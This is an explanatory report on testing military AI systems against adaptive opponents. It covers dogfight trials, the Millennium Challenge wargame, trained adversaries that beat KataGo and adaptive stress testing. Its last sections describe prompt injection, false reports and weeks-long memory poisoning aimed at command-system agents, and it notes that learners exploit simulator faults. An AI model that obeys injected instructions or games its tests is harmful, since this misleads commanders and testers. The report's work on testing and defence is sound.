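The conditions favoured the program. It had perfect information about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues list among the trial's unrealistic features, and its main strength was accurate shooting while the aircraft flew towards each other. Air Force training rules prohibit human pilots from passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and limit the angles from which they may fire. Unlike the program, Banger had spent his career forming habits around those rules. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, called the setting a "limited environment" in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

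DARPA then moved to real aircraft. In September 2023, an AI program flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against an F-16 with a human pilot over Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air, and they continued in 2024. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the team had made 21 test flights since December 2022 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet to each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights.

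Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reported that officials would not give the win-loss record, citing national security. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that the purpose was to establish that the AI could be tested safely, and that gaps remained between simulated and real flights. The flights are therefore better evidence about safety than about combat performance. They also left out the very close passes that a simulator allows.

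In these flights, the AI side clearly could change between rounds. The test team loaded new software while the aircraft waited to take off, and switched versions in the air between combat sets. This is useful for development, but a tester has to record which version fought which round. DARPA and the Air Force did not describe any chance for the opposing pilot to study the AI and return with new tactics. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training AI for air combat, lists non-cooperative adversaries, real-world sensors and contested environments among the things the X-62A had not yet integrated.

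In the HAVE HEAT project, which ended in April 2026, the X-62A's AI used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, the AI locked onto the target itself, whereas human operators had done so in the earlier dogfights.

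The published result gives the number of successes but not the number of attempts, and the magazine's account does not make clear whether the T-38's pilot could evade, hide in cloud or change tactics between flights. If the T-38 flew a planned course, the 27 intercepts are a fixed test with a live target. The trial is among the best-documented recent tests of a military AI system against a crewed opponent, but AlphaDogfight is the clearer public example of a person adapting to the AI from one round to the next.

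### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Militaries divide simulation into live, virtual and constructive forms, and the air combat trials used all three. In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment, but the shots are simulated. In a virtual one, real people operate simulated equipment, as Banger did. In a constructive one, simulated people operate simulated equipment, although a real person may give them orders.

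| | Example | Pace | Main expense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | X-62A against a crewed F-16 | 21 test flights in about ten months | Aircraft, crews, ranges and instruments | Safety rules, and few repetitions |
| Virtual | Banger against Heron's program | Five fights in one event | Simulators and expert players' time | The players know that they cannot die |
| Constructive | Heron's program against Lockheed Martin's | 20 fights, run faster than real time | Building the model and checking it against reality | Faults in the model become faults in the result |

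An hour of F-16 flying costs more than ten thousand dollars, and a dogfight needs at least two aircraft. The equipment used to run a trial can cost far more. Congress gave the Missile Defense Agency $530 million in fiscal 2025 towards replacing two ageing ships that track missiles in flight tests, according to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the March 2026 annual report by the operational test office (DOT&E). The money covers one replacement ship and part of the other.

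Once the model exists, a constructive simulation costs almost nothing to run, so developers use these simulations to train automated opponents. But someone has to compare the model with live results, and do so again whenever either side's equipment changes, so simulation still depends on expensive live tests. DOT&E considers live testing of every combat scenario "simply not feasible" and wants simulation to fill the gaps, provided that testers check it rigorously and continuously.

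Virtual trials also let pilots practise tactics that the services would not show on an open range, where an enemy could be watching. In the Joint Simulation Environment, pilots fly linked cockpit simulators against dense air defences. Testers can mix live and virtual trials by feeding simulated threats to a real aircraft in flight. This mixing creates its own faults, as the organisers of a very large wargame found in 2002.

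### Enemies that testers cannot obtain

Even a free opposing force needs suitable equipment. DOT&E's chapter on resources is the most detailed public account of what US testers lack. For full-scale trials of aircraft and air defences, the Pentagon needs enough aggressor aircraft with electronically scanned radars, digital jammers and infrared sensors to represent modern enemy fighters. The Army has lost the use of the fighters that once represented the enemy for its air defence units, and has to borrow aircraft from the other services.

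The gaps extend to other threat surrogates, which are targets, emitters and vehicles that imitate enemy equipment. The Navy needs a moving target that behaves like a diesel-electric submarine, and supersonic target missiles that can weave and dive as some real missiles do. Test ranges need movable shells of enemy air defence vehicles with the right coatings, camouflage and decoys. Testers of the vehicle-finding drone would need the same equipment, because a drone that finds bare plywood tanks may still miss camouflaged vehicles or mistake decoys for real ones.

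Models of enemy weapons are scarce too. Recent programmes for ships' electronic warfare systems, which are meant to detect and mislead incoming missiles, had only two threat models that were validated by the intelligence services and available for operational testing. Two models can show whether a system copes with two versions of the threat, but an enemy can change a missile's radar with a software update. According to DOT&E, the strongest potential enemies are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated, detailed models of them.

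An office that reports on shortages has a reason to ask for more, and its chapter lists needs without counting the tests each one spoiled. Still, the shortages limit what an opposing force can do, however free its rules are. An aggressor pilot without a modern jammer, for example, cannot discover a clever way to use one.

### The 2002 Millennium Challenge

In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran a wargame called Millennium Challenge, set in the Gulf in 2007. Congress had ordered the wargame, which cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people at 17 simulation sites and nine sites with live forces. The command wanted to assess new ideas for winning wars quickly with better information. A US force called Blue fought Red, an unnamed regional power commanded by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. Zenko's account, *Millennium Challenge* (2015), draws on the command's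 final report and interviews with most of the senior officials.

Van Riper expected Blue to attack, so he attacked first, launching missiles from the shore, aircraft and commercial ships and sending in speedboats full of explosives. Within about ten minutes, he had sunk 19 ships, including the carrier. The controllers refloated the fleet and the game continued.

Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) describes how he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights because he knew that Blue could intercept his communications. Blue's database contained this information, along with a note that Red was rehearsing simultaneous missile strikes on a valuable ship. Yet the controllers modeled Red as switching to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed its main network. Blue and the controllers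 had the facts available but were surprised because they expected Red to act differently. The Pentagon declassified the report in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

The controllers then limited what Red could do. Van Riper listed each limit, the reason the controllers gave for it, and how much he thought it would damage the assessment.

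| Limit on Red | Organisers' reason | Damage, in Van Riper's view |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on Blue's forces while they deployed, before play began | Blue could not revise its opening orders in time | Moderate |
| No major attacks at night unless Blue acted first | Too few staff to run the game around the clock | Significant |
| No shooting down of certain transport aircraft | The deployment computer had too little spare memory | Moderate to significant |
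| No chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander; later, Blue's reply would have been too secret for the game | Significant |
| From 29 July, the exercise director gave Red's forces their orders | Blue had not created the conditions for its landings | Very significant |

After 29 July, controllers told Red's air defence units to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find Red's commander in the simulation, so they set his location each day until his planned death on 9 August. Van Riper had stepped down as commander by then. He wrote that Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy who could win.

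General Buck Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, gave the organisers' side at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He distinguished an exercise, which measures how well troops carry out existing doctrine, from an experiment, which tests new ideas, and thought Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise. Real troops had to make real landings, and their transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because the services needed them for operations. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the organisers could do neither. Kernan denied that they had decided the outcome beforehand but regretted having promised "free play".

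Kernan also had a reasonable objection to the sinking. The live ships had to use training lanes close to the shore, and the simulation copied their positions, which put the virtual fleet within easy reach of Red's missiles. The Navy protested that it would never fight that way. The organisers had also turned off some of the simulated ships' defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. Van Riper's report mentions a different fault, which kept Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. When a retired naval officer removed all the hits by those missiles from his assessment, only one more ship survived. His reassessment did not correct for the fleet's position or the disabled defences.

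The ten-minute defeat is therefore weak evidence that Red's plan would have sunk a real carrier group. Blue's later success is even weaker evidence for the new concepts, because the controllers had removed the opponent. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", but Zenko also quotes its admission that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

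Refloating the ships was defensible because it gave Blue a chance to learn from the defeat, and Blue did fend off Red's next attacks. Kernan also held back two of the four main concepts for more work, so the organisers did not approve everything they had tested. Their mistake was to restrict the simulated enemy to keep the live landings on schedule, when they could have run the simulation again. Kernan said afterwards that he would prefer to test such concepts in simulation, where the staff can stop, reset and repeat.

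The equivalent in the drone trial would be a general arriving to watch the company defend the bridge after the column has already crossed by another road. The controllers may restart the column for the general, but they should record the crossing as Red's win, mark where free play ended, and exclude anything after that point from the evidence for fielding the drone. Van Riper's ratings are a good model for the record, but neither commander should assign them.

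Commanders were tempted to overrule wargames long before there was software to test. The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) recounted that in a wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese umpires cancelled the sinking of several Japanese carriers because the result had offended the officers who planned the operation. The US Navy sank four Japanese carriers in the battle.

### AI as the system under test, and AI as a player

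A wargame can test an AI system or use one to play a side. In a test, people play the enemy and try to defeat a force that relies on the AI. The game has to include the actual software, or at least a copy whose behaviour testers have checked. If it uses an assumed detection rate in place of a drone's software, for example, the players can learn how to use such a drone, but they are not testing it.

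When AI plays the enemy, the result depends on how closely it resembles a real one. The laboratory that ran AlphaDogfight wrote a range of opponents for the companies' programs to fight. The simplest flew straight and level. A scripted one could recognise an aircraft closing in from behind and slow down sharply to make it overshoot, but it always reacted in the same way, so it was not adaptive. The most advanced had learned by playing against copies of itself. The laboratory gave these opponents to the companies before the first event so that they could train against them. This helped development, but it meant that a high score partly reflected familiarity with the opponents.

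An AI player that beats the system under test has found a weakness, unless it won by exploiting a fault in the simulation. If it loses, testers learn much less, because a human enemy might think of something outside the moves the AI player's designers gave it. The AlphaDogfight opponents, for example, could not have landed and attacked the other side's fuel trucks.

Wargames with AI players can be repeated many times, which is rarely practical with human players. Millennium Challenge, for example, ran only once. A staff of experienced officers might play three games in a week, and by the third they will know each other's habits. With so few games, one lucky roll or one unusually gifted player can determine the result, and statistics can only partly correct for that. Live trials are just as hard to repeat, and range safety rules also limit what the opposing force may try.

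Human wargames also depend heavily on expert judgement. After Van Riper's attack, the retired naval officer counted major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, they had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue. In a game about the drone, a referee might have to decide whether smoke hides the column from the camera or whether tired operators notice a decoy. Testers can ask two referees to rule separately, without knowing which side each ruling favours, and report how often they disagree. If a disagreement would change who holds the bridge, testers should settle the question on a range with real smoke and a real drone.

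## Automated opponents that search for weaknesses

Software can play the enemy far more often than people can. The planners of the drone trial might afford twenty crossings of the bridge, each with an armoured column, an infantry company and referees. If a simulated crossing takes ten seconds on one processor, a hundred processors can run 864,000 of them in a day. Good human opponents are also scarce, while a program can play at any hour and in every version of the test.

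The program is an adaptive opponent only if it uses the results of earlier crossings to choose its next move, and testers need a way to measure how much it gains by doing so.

### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent gains against a fixed strategy than against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, perfect play means choosing each option at random a third of the time, and no opponent can expect to gain against it.

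Suppose a player chooses rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 30 per cent. Against an opponent who chooses at random, this player breaks even on average, so a fixed test with random opponents would not reveal the weakness even after a million rounds. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of rounds, loses 30 per cent and draws the rest, for an average gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per round. No opponent can do better, so the player's exploitability is 0.1.

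In general, let v(s, o) be the average result of strategy s against opponent o, and v* the result when both sides play perfectly. Then:

exploitability(s) = v* − min over o of v(s, o)

Here v* is 0 and the worst result is −0.1. Computers can work out this minimum exactly for small games, but not for Go, which has around 10^170 decision points, or for a battle.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) estimates a program's exploitability by training an opponent to beat it. Once the program's strategy is frozen, it becomes part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best strategy against it. The researchers tested this on a program that plays Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. The program lost an average of 0.72 chips a game to a strong general player, but about 2.2 chips a game to an opponent trained to beat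 it. An exact calculation showed that the program was slightly more exploitable than a player who chose at random.

### Freezing the system and training an opponent

To test the drone this way, testers would first freeze its software so that all results apply to the same version. They would then run a copy in a simulation where a learning program commands the column, choosing among the routes, times, coverings and decoys that the threat model allows. The program earns a reward for each vehicle that crosses the bridge. Its early choices are poor, but it repeats those that get vehicles across.

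When the program stops improving or the budget runs out, the testers record its best result, the number of crossings and computing time it needed, and its access to the drone's model. After engineers repair the weakness, the testers run the old opponent again to check the repair. They also train a new opponent against the repaired version, because the old one's tactics have become a fixed test.

Suppose a scripted column gets one vehicle across on average, while a trained opponent gets five across after 200,000 practice crossings. After the repair, the old opponent gets only one across, but a new opponent trained against the repaired system gets four across after two million. The worst known result has barely changed, but finding it now takes ten times as much practice. A battalion with a few wrecked drones might be unable to do that much practice, but a national laboratory with a working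 drone probably could.

Timbers and colleagues give another reason to record search effort. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the right opponent beats both every time. However, an opponent that beats the strong program is harder to find.

The trained opponent's result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a search that tried only "always rock" and "always scissors" would find no weakness. In the small games that Timbers and colleagues could solve exactly, their trained opponents found between 86 and nearly 100 per cent of the true exploitability. In a larger game, two-player Texas Hold'em, they found only 69 per cent of the exploitability of a player who always matched the other's bet, while a simpler method built on poker knowledge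 found 99 per cent. Against a player who chose at random, the trained opponents found 99 per cent and the simpler method 65 per cent. Testers should run several different kinds of search and report the highest exploitability that any of them finds.

Testing with random disturbances takes fewer resources than training an opponent, but it can miss much more. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared a trained adversary that blocked some of a game-playing program's moves with one that blocked moves at random. The trained adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as the random one in a small poker game with 50 possible situations, and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531. If this pattern holds elsewhere, random testing becomes less informative as systems become more complex, but the evidence comes from one family of poker games.

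### The adversaries that beat KataGo

The best-known trained adversaries beat KataGo, a free Go program. KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself, and it looks ahead before each move. Users can set the amount of search, which is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. At 4,096 visits per move, the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players.

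In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversary programs against KataGo, a Go AI whose parameters they kept fixed. An adversary could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and use the output to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's parameters. In a game, it could only place stones or pass. An adversary learns little if it loses every game, so the researchers started each one against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

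One adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against the Go program KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo against early passing, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

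So they trained another adversary against the repaired program. It drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 95.7 per cent of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games against the unrepaired version at ten million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end home computers. Training the adversary took 2,223 processor days, about 14 per cent of the processor time used to train KataGo.

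Both adversaries play Go badly enough that human amateurs beat them. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring attack from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games by hand against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. KataGo had been available since 2019 and many professionals trained with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

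In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where a ring attack had already begun. A network released the following May won all 50 games against the old ring adversary, using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor days. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47 per cent of its games against the same network playing at 4,096 visits per move.

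Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked later KataGo networks that had practised more against rings. They ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a copy of KataGo took turns to learn. They also trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case KataGo's older design had caused the weakness. The table shows how new adversaries did against each. The 27 per cent comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary.

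| Program | Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A year of practice against rings | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Further practice, including against the two attacks above | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
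| KataGo after nine rounds | Alternating attack and repair | Ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same | Ring from a fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| New transformer program | Different network design | New ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. The adversary needed only 6 per cent as much computing to find this attack as KataGo's training used. The fresh adversary that attacked the nine-round program needed less than 5 per cent.

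The defences did make attacks harder. The same fresh adversary won only 4 per cent of games when the nine-round program used 4,096 visits. That program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had practised against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, but that an attacker who can adapt has the advantage. Their nine-round defence was slow to build, because training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

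These results apply to networks from 2024 and earlier. According to KataGo's training website, the main project moved in August and September 2026 to transformer networks that are stronger than all earlier models. Nobody appears to have published an attack on them. Their ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, which could all share the same weakness, so a higher rating is not evidence that ring attacks have stopped working.

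Go should be an easy case for a defender because the rules are fixed, the adversary has few legal moves each turn, and KataGo played against opponents throughout its training. A drone's opponent has many more options, and the drone's model is not far better than a human at recognising tanks. But KataGo's adversaries could play against a copy of the system without limit, and a battlefield enemy may not have that access.

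### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure. An adversary that only has to cause a failure can often do so in a useless way, such as making a self-driving car crash by having an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and its use on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend.

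The tester needs a simulator and a model of how likely each disturbance is, such as a gust or another pilot's turn. A learning program chooses the disturbances step by step. If x₁ to x_T are the disturbances in one run, and p(x_t) is the probability of each, the program tries to find:

max p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T), subject to the run ending in failure

The program earns a large reward if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise it loses points according to how far the aircraft were from colliding, so a narrow miss scores better than a wide one. At every step it also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so rarer events carry larger penalties. Suppose one path to a collision needs five manoeuvres that each have a probability of 0.1, and another needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of one in a hundred million. The penalties add up to about −11.5 for the first path and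 −18.4 for the second, so the path with five fairly ordinary manoeuvres scores higher.

The method does not need access to the internal workings of the system under test. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration as finished software and could not see their internal state. They controlled only the simulator's random number generator, which determined how the simulated pilots flew when they had no warning to follow.

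Researchers used a program to search 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft for near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program found them in 18 encounters, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. A search that found nothing was inconclusive, because a near collision could have been impossible from that starting point or the program could have missed it.

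Several of the three-aircraft failures had the same cause. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, so in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the system instructed them all to fly at the same vertical rate, which kept them on a collision course. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Many other failures required combinations of maneuvers that real pilots hardly ever fly, such as a sharp turn during a rapid descent.

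Lee and colleagues also searched for paths on which ACAS X failed and TCAS, the older system it was replacing, did not. They found 28, from 10 of the 2,700 encounters they searched. They also found 39 paths, from 22 encounters, on which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. Testers could use the same method to search for regressions in a new version of a weapon.

Others have since used the method on different machines. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that predicts an aircraft's path, and found more failures, and more likely ones, than their baseline methods did (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*). *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to self-driving cars, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) covers its use in assessing ships' systems.

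The method needs one change before testers can use it to model an enemy. Lee and colleagues could ignore the possibility of a pilot suddenly diving at another aircraft because airline pilots don't do that, but an enemy pilot might do it on purpose. A rare tactic becomes common once an enemy learns that it works, as with the netting that hides a tank. Testers could replace the probability of each disturbance with a measure of the money, time or risk it would require from the enemy. The search would then look for the way to defeat the drone that scores lowest on this measure, within a limit set by the threat model.

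### Learned opponents for drones and aircraft

Recent research on aircraft uses learned opponents mainly in training. According to *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase and evade each other, training against static or scripted opponents typically produces behaviour that copes badly with new tactics. Researchers therefore often use self-play, but simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, one side learns to play paper, the other switches to scissors, the first switches to rock, and the cycle repeats. Remedies include keeping a pool of past opponents to train against and practising most against those that win most often.

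In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), one program learns to fly the aircraft and another learns to destabilise it. They take turns learning, and whatever one gains the other loses. The adversary represents errors in the engineers' model of the aircraft. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) gives the adversary a share of the controls of a drone flying among obstacles. If the share is 0.2, the drone's movement is 80 per cent its own program's choice and 20 per cent the adversary's. A larger share makes the opponent stronger, but a planner would find it hard to say which real jammer or spoofer corresponds to 20 per cent.

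These methods may produce tougher drones, but an opponent that helped to train a drone is a poor test of it. KataGo played millions of games against itself and still had the ring weakness. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, its developer explained that rings are rare in self-play, so the network trained on too few of them to learn how they work. A tester therefore needs an opponent that the developer has never had access to.

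### The gap between simulation and reality

A Go simulator is the game itself, so an attack that works in the laboratory also works on a public server. But a simulated battlefield is a model of a real one, so a search will find some failures that would not happen in reality and miss some that would. In the ACAS X simulator, for example, the sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed a warning after a fixed delay. The simulator also left out the earlier alerts that tell pilots about nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues judged that some of the collisions it produced were even rarer than their model predicted.

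A learning program makes this worse because it repeats whatever earns a reward, including exploiting faults in the simulator. If the simulated drone cannot see through a certain kind of bush because a programmer gave the bush the wrong density, the column will soon hide behind that kind of bush on every crossing. Human players might also find the fault, but they would probably recognise it as one.

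Testers should treat the tactics that the search finds as possible weaknesses and check them on a range. Suppose the search finds 40 tactics that get the column past the drones. If testers try ten of them with real vehicles and six work, their best estimate is that about 24 of the 40 are real weaknesses, though so few trials leave a range of roughly 10 to 35. Discovering those tactics through live trials alone could have taken hundreds of trials. Testers should also run live trials of some crossings that the simulated drones won easily, because only those can reveal failures that the simulation misses.

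Testers can also run the search in several versions of the simulator, with different weather, sensor noise and vehicle speeds, and prioritize tactics that work in most of them. These methods don't make up for enemy equipment missing from the simulation, and validated models of enemy weapons are scarce.

### Attacks no enemy would make, and attacks the machine misses

Even in a perfect simulator, a search may find failures that no enemy could or would cause. Wang and colleagues criticise another group's attack on KataGo for this reason. That attack added two stones to the board as if KataGo had chosen one of the moves, but an attacker who could force a move could make KataGo resign. Wang and colleagues required their own adversaries to win by legal play. The equivalent for the drone is to give the learned opponent only the actions in the threat model, at realistic speeds and costs.

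An opponent may also cause failures by acting against its own side's interests. This is a known problem in cooperative games, where an adversary can make any partner look bad by refusing to do its share. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a training method that prevents such sabotage and still finds real weaknesses in trained programs. A simulated commander who sacrifices nine tanks to get one across may need a similar constraint, unless intelligence suggests that the real commander would accept those losses.

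The most direct check is to have people try the tactic. A Go expert used the ring attack by hand, which showed that the weakness didn't depend on a computer's precision. A test team could describe the machine's best tactic to an opposing force and see whether tired crews in real vehicles can carry it out.

People also try things that a trained opponent doesn't. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained an opponent against programs that play a two-player fighting game, and it learned to beat each of them more than half the time. Human players also beat the programs fairly consistently, by staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks. A person can explain such a simple trick to others in a sentence, which makes it more dangerous in a war than one that only a computer can perform.

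A trained opponent also tends to stop searching once it has a winning method. According to KataGo's developer, ring positions vary so much that any one adversary will probably find one or two flaws, more or less by chance, and exploit those without discovering the many others. Some newer methods search for variety instead. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) contrasts self-play, which seeks the most robust strategy, with a search for all the ways to beat a given opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that looks for many different situations in which a program plays badly, without training an opponent. For engineers repairing a system, finding many different weaknesses is more useful than finding one that can be exploited every time.

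Human and automated opponents can also build on each other's discoveries. After the ring attack became public, Go players found new versions of it in online games, and KataGo's developer added positions from both the players and the researchers' programs to its training. A test programme could pass successful tactics between its human and automated opponents between rounds, while keeping one human team and one automated opponent that have seen none of them.

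## Testing language models and AI agents in command systems

The vehicle-finding drone's model has one job, so testers can label a thousand pictures and count its mistakes. A headquarters might use a general language model to summarise a patrol's messages, draft an order and compare plans for holding the bridge. For much of this work, nobody can write down the right answer beforehand. Two good officers may rank the plans differently, and the same model may change its ranking when run twice on the same reports.

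Agents are even harder to test because they work in many steps. An agent divides a goal into tasks, chooses which databases or sensors to query, hands some of the work to other agents and keeps notes for the next shift. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a small mistake can grow, and the final answer can look reasonable even if the agent took a step it had no authority to take. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI excludes generative AI, so test teams have to work out much of the method themselves.

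### Use in late 2026

Since December 2025, the Pentagon has offered its staff commercial language models through a portal, GenAI.mil. According to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026), 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the portal by September 2026, about 500,000 of them almost every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that higher figure to another official. The two counts differ in date or method, because one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal. The lower count matches a figure from July and may be out of date. Staff have also built about 100,000 agents on the portal.

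Much of this is office work, but command systems now use the same kinds of model. Eight companies agreed in May to put their models on classified networks, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). During the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven, Palantir's targeting system. It generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). In June, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement.

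### Attacks through what the model reads

An enemy can influence a language model in a headquarters without breaking into its computers, because the model reads material that the enemy can write. Intercepted messages, captured documents, photographs and social media posts can all carry hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent can treat retrieved text as both data and instruction, so checking the text's format does not show that it is safe. Adaptive attackers have beaten most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

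An enemy can also mislead an agent with plausible false reports. A false message reporting twelve tanks on the north road contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions will let it through. A program that blocks forbidden actions will not help either, because the agent is supposed to rank options, and the message only changes the ranking. Human analysts believe some false reports too, but an enemy cannot test reports on a copy of the analyst first. If the headquarters uses a commercial model, the enemy may be able to buy access to a similar version and try out reports until the ranking changes.

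The closeness of that relative also matters to testers, because the version they examined may differ from the one troops use. In September 2026, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and described early deployments of leading models tuned for the military (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). As with a retrained drone, earlier test results may not hold for the replacements or the tuned versions. Even when the model stays the same, an administrator can change the agent's instructions, connect a new database or give it another tool.

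### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard and colleagues examined how far established test methods still work for agents in command and control. They screened 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then examined what each practice assumes about the system being tested and identified eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents.

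| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two similar requests can lead to very different actions |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its sources as it works |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and agents can join after certification |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Variation in an early step spreads to later ones |
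| Evidence holds until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents send each other free text that no specification covers |
| An operator can supervise the system | The operator has more to check and less time |

The study treats these as weaknesses in the assurance case, a structured argument that links test evidence to a claim about the fielded system. A test team can follow every procedure and record its results accurately, yet have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. Richard and colleagues inferred this from the methods and the properties of agents, without running an experiment. They used public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of the problems.

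An adaptive enemy makes several of them worse, including the assumption about inputs. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the sea for a group of warships and decides which ships and aircraft to query when it finds a gap. If the enemy notices that conflicting reports from one area always draw the patrol aircraft there, it can create a conflict in the east to leave the west unwatched. A list of inputs drawn up before the test would miss this. The red team needs to see where the agent looks, as far as the threat model allows, and change its reports in response.

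An enemy can change the system under test through its memory, without touching its software. The agent in the same scenario passes its picture of the situation to each new shift, and the relieving officer cannot tell which parts are observations and which are the agent's own inferences. An enemy could spend two weeks planting small false reports that do no harm until the day of an attack. Configuration records would still show the version that passed its tests, although the agent would now be starting from a different picture. Clearing its memory every night would remove the planted material, but also the continuity that makes the agent useful. Testers therefore have to attack an agent that has been running for weeks, as well as a fresh one.

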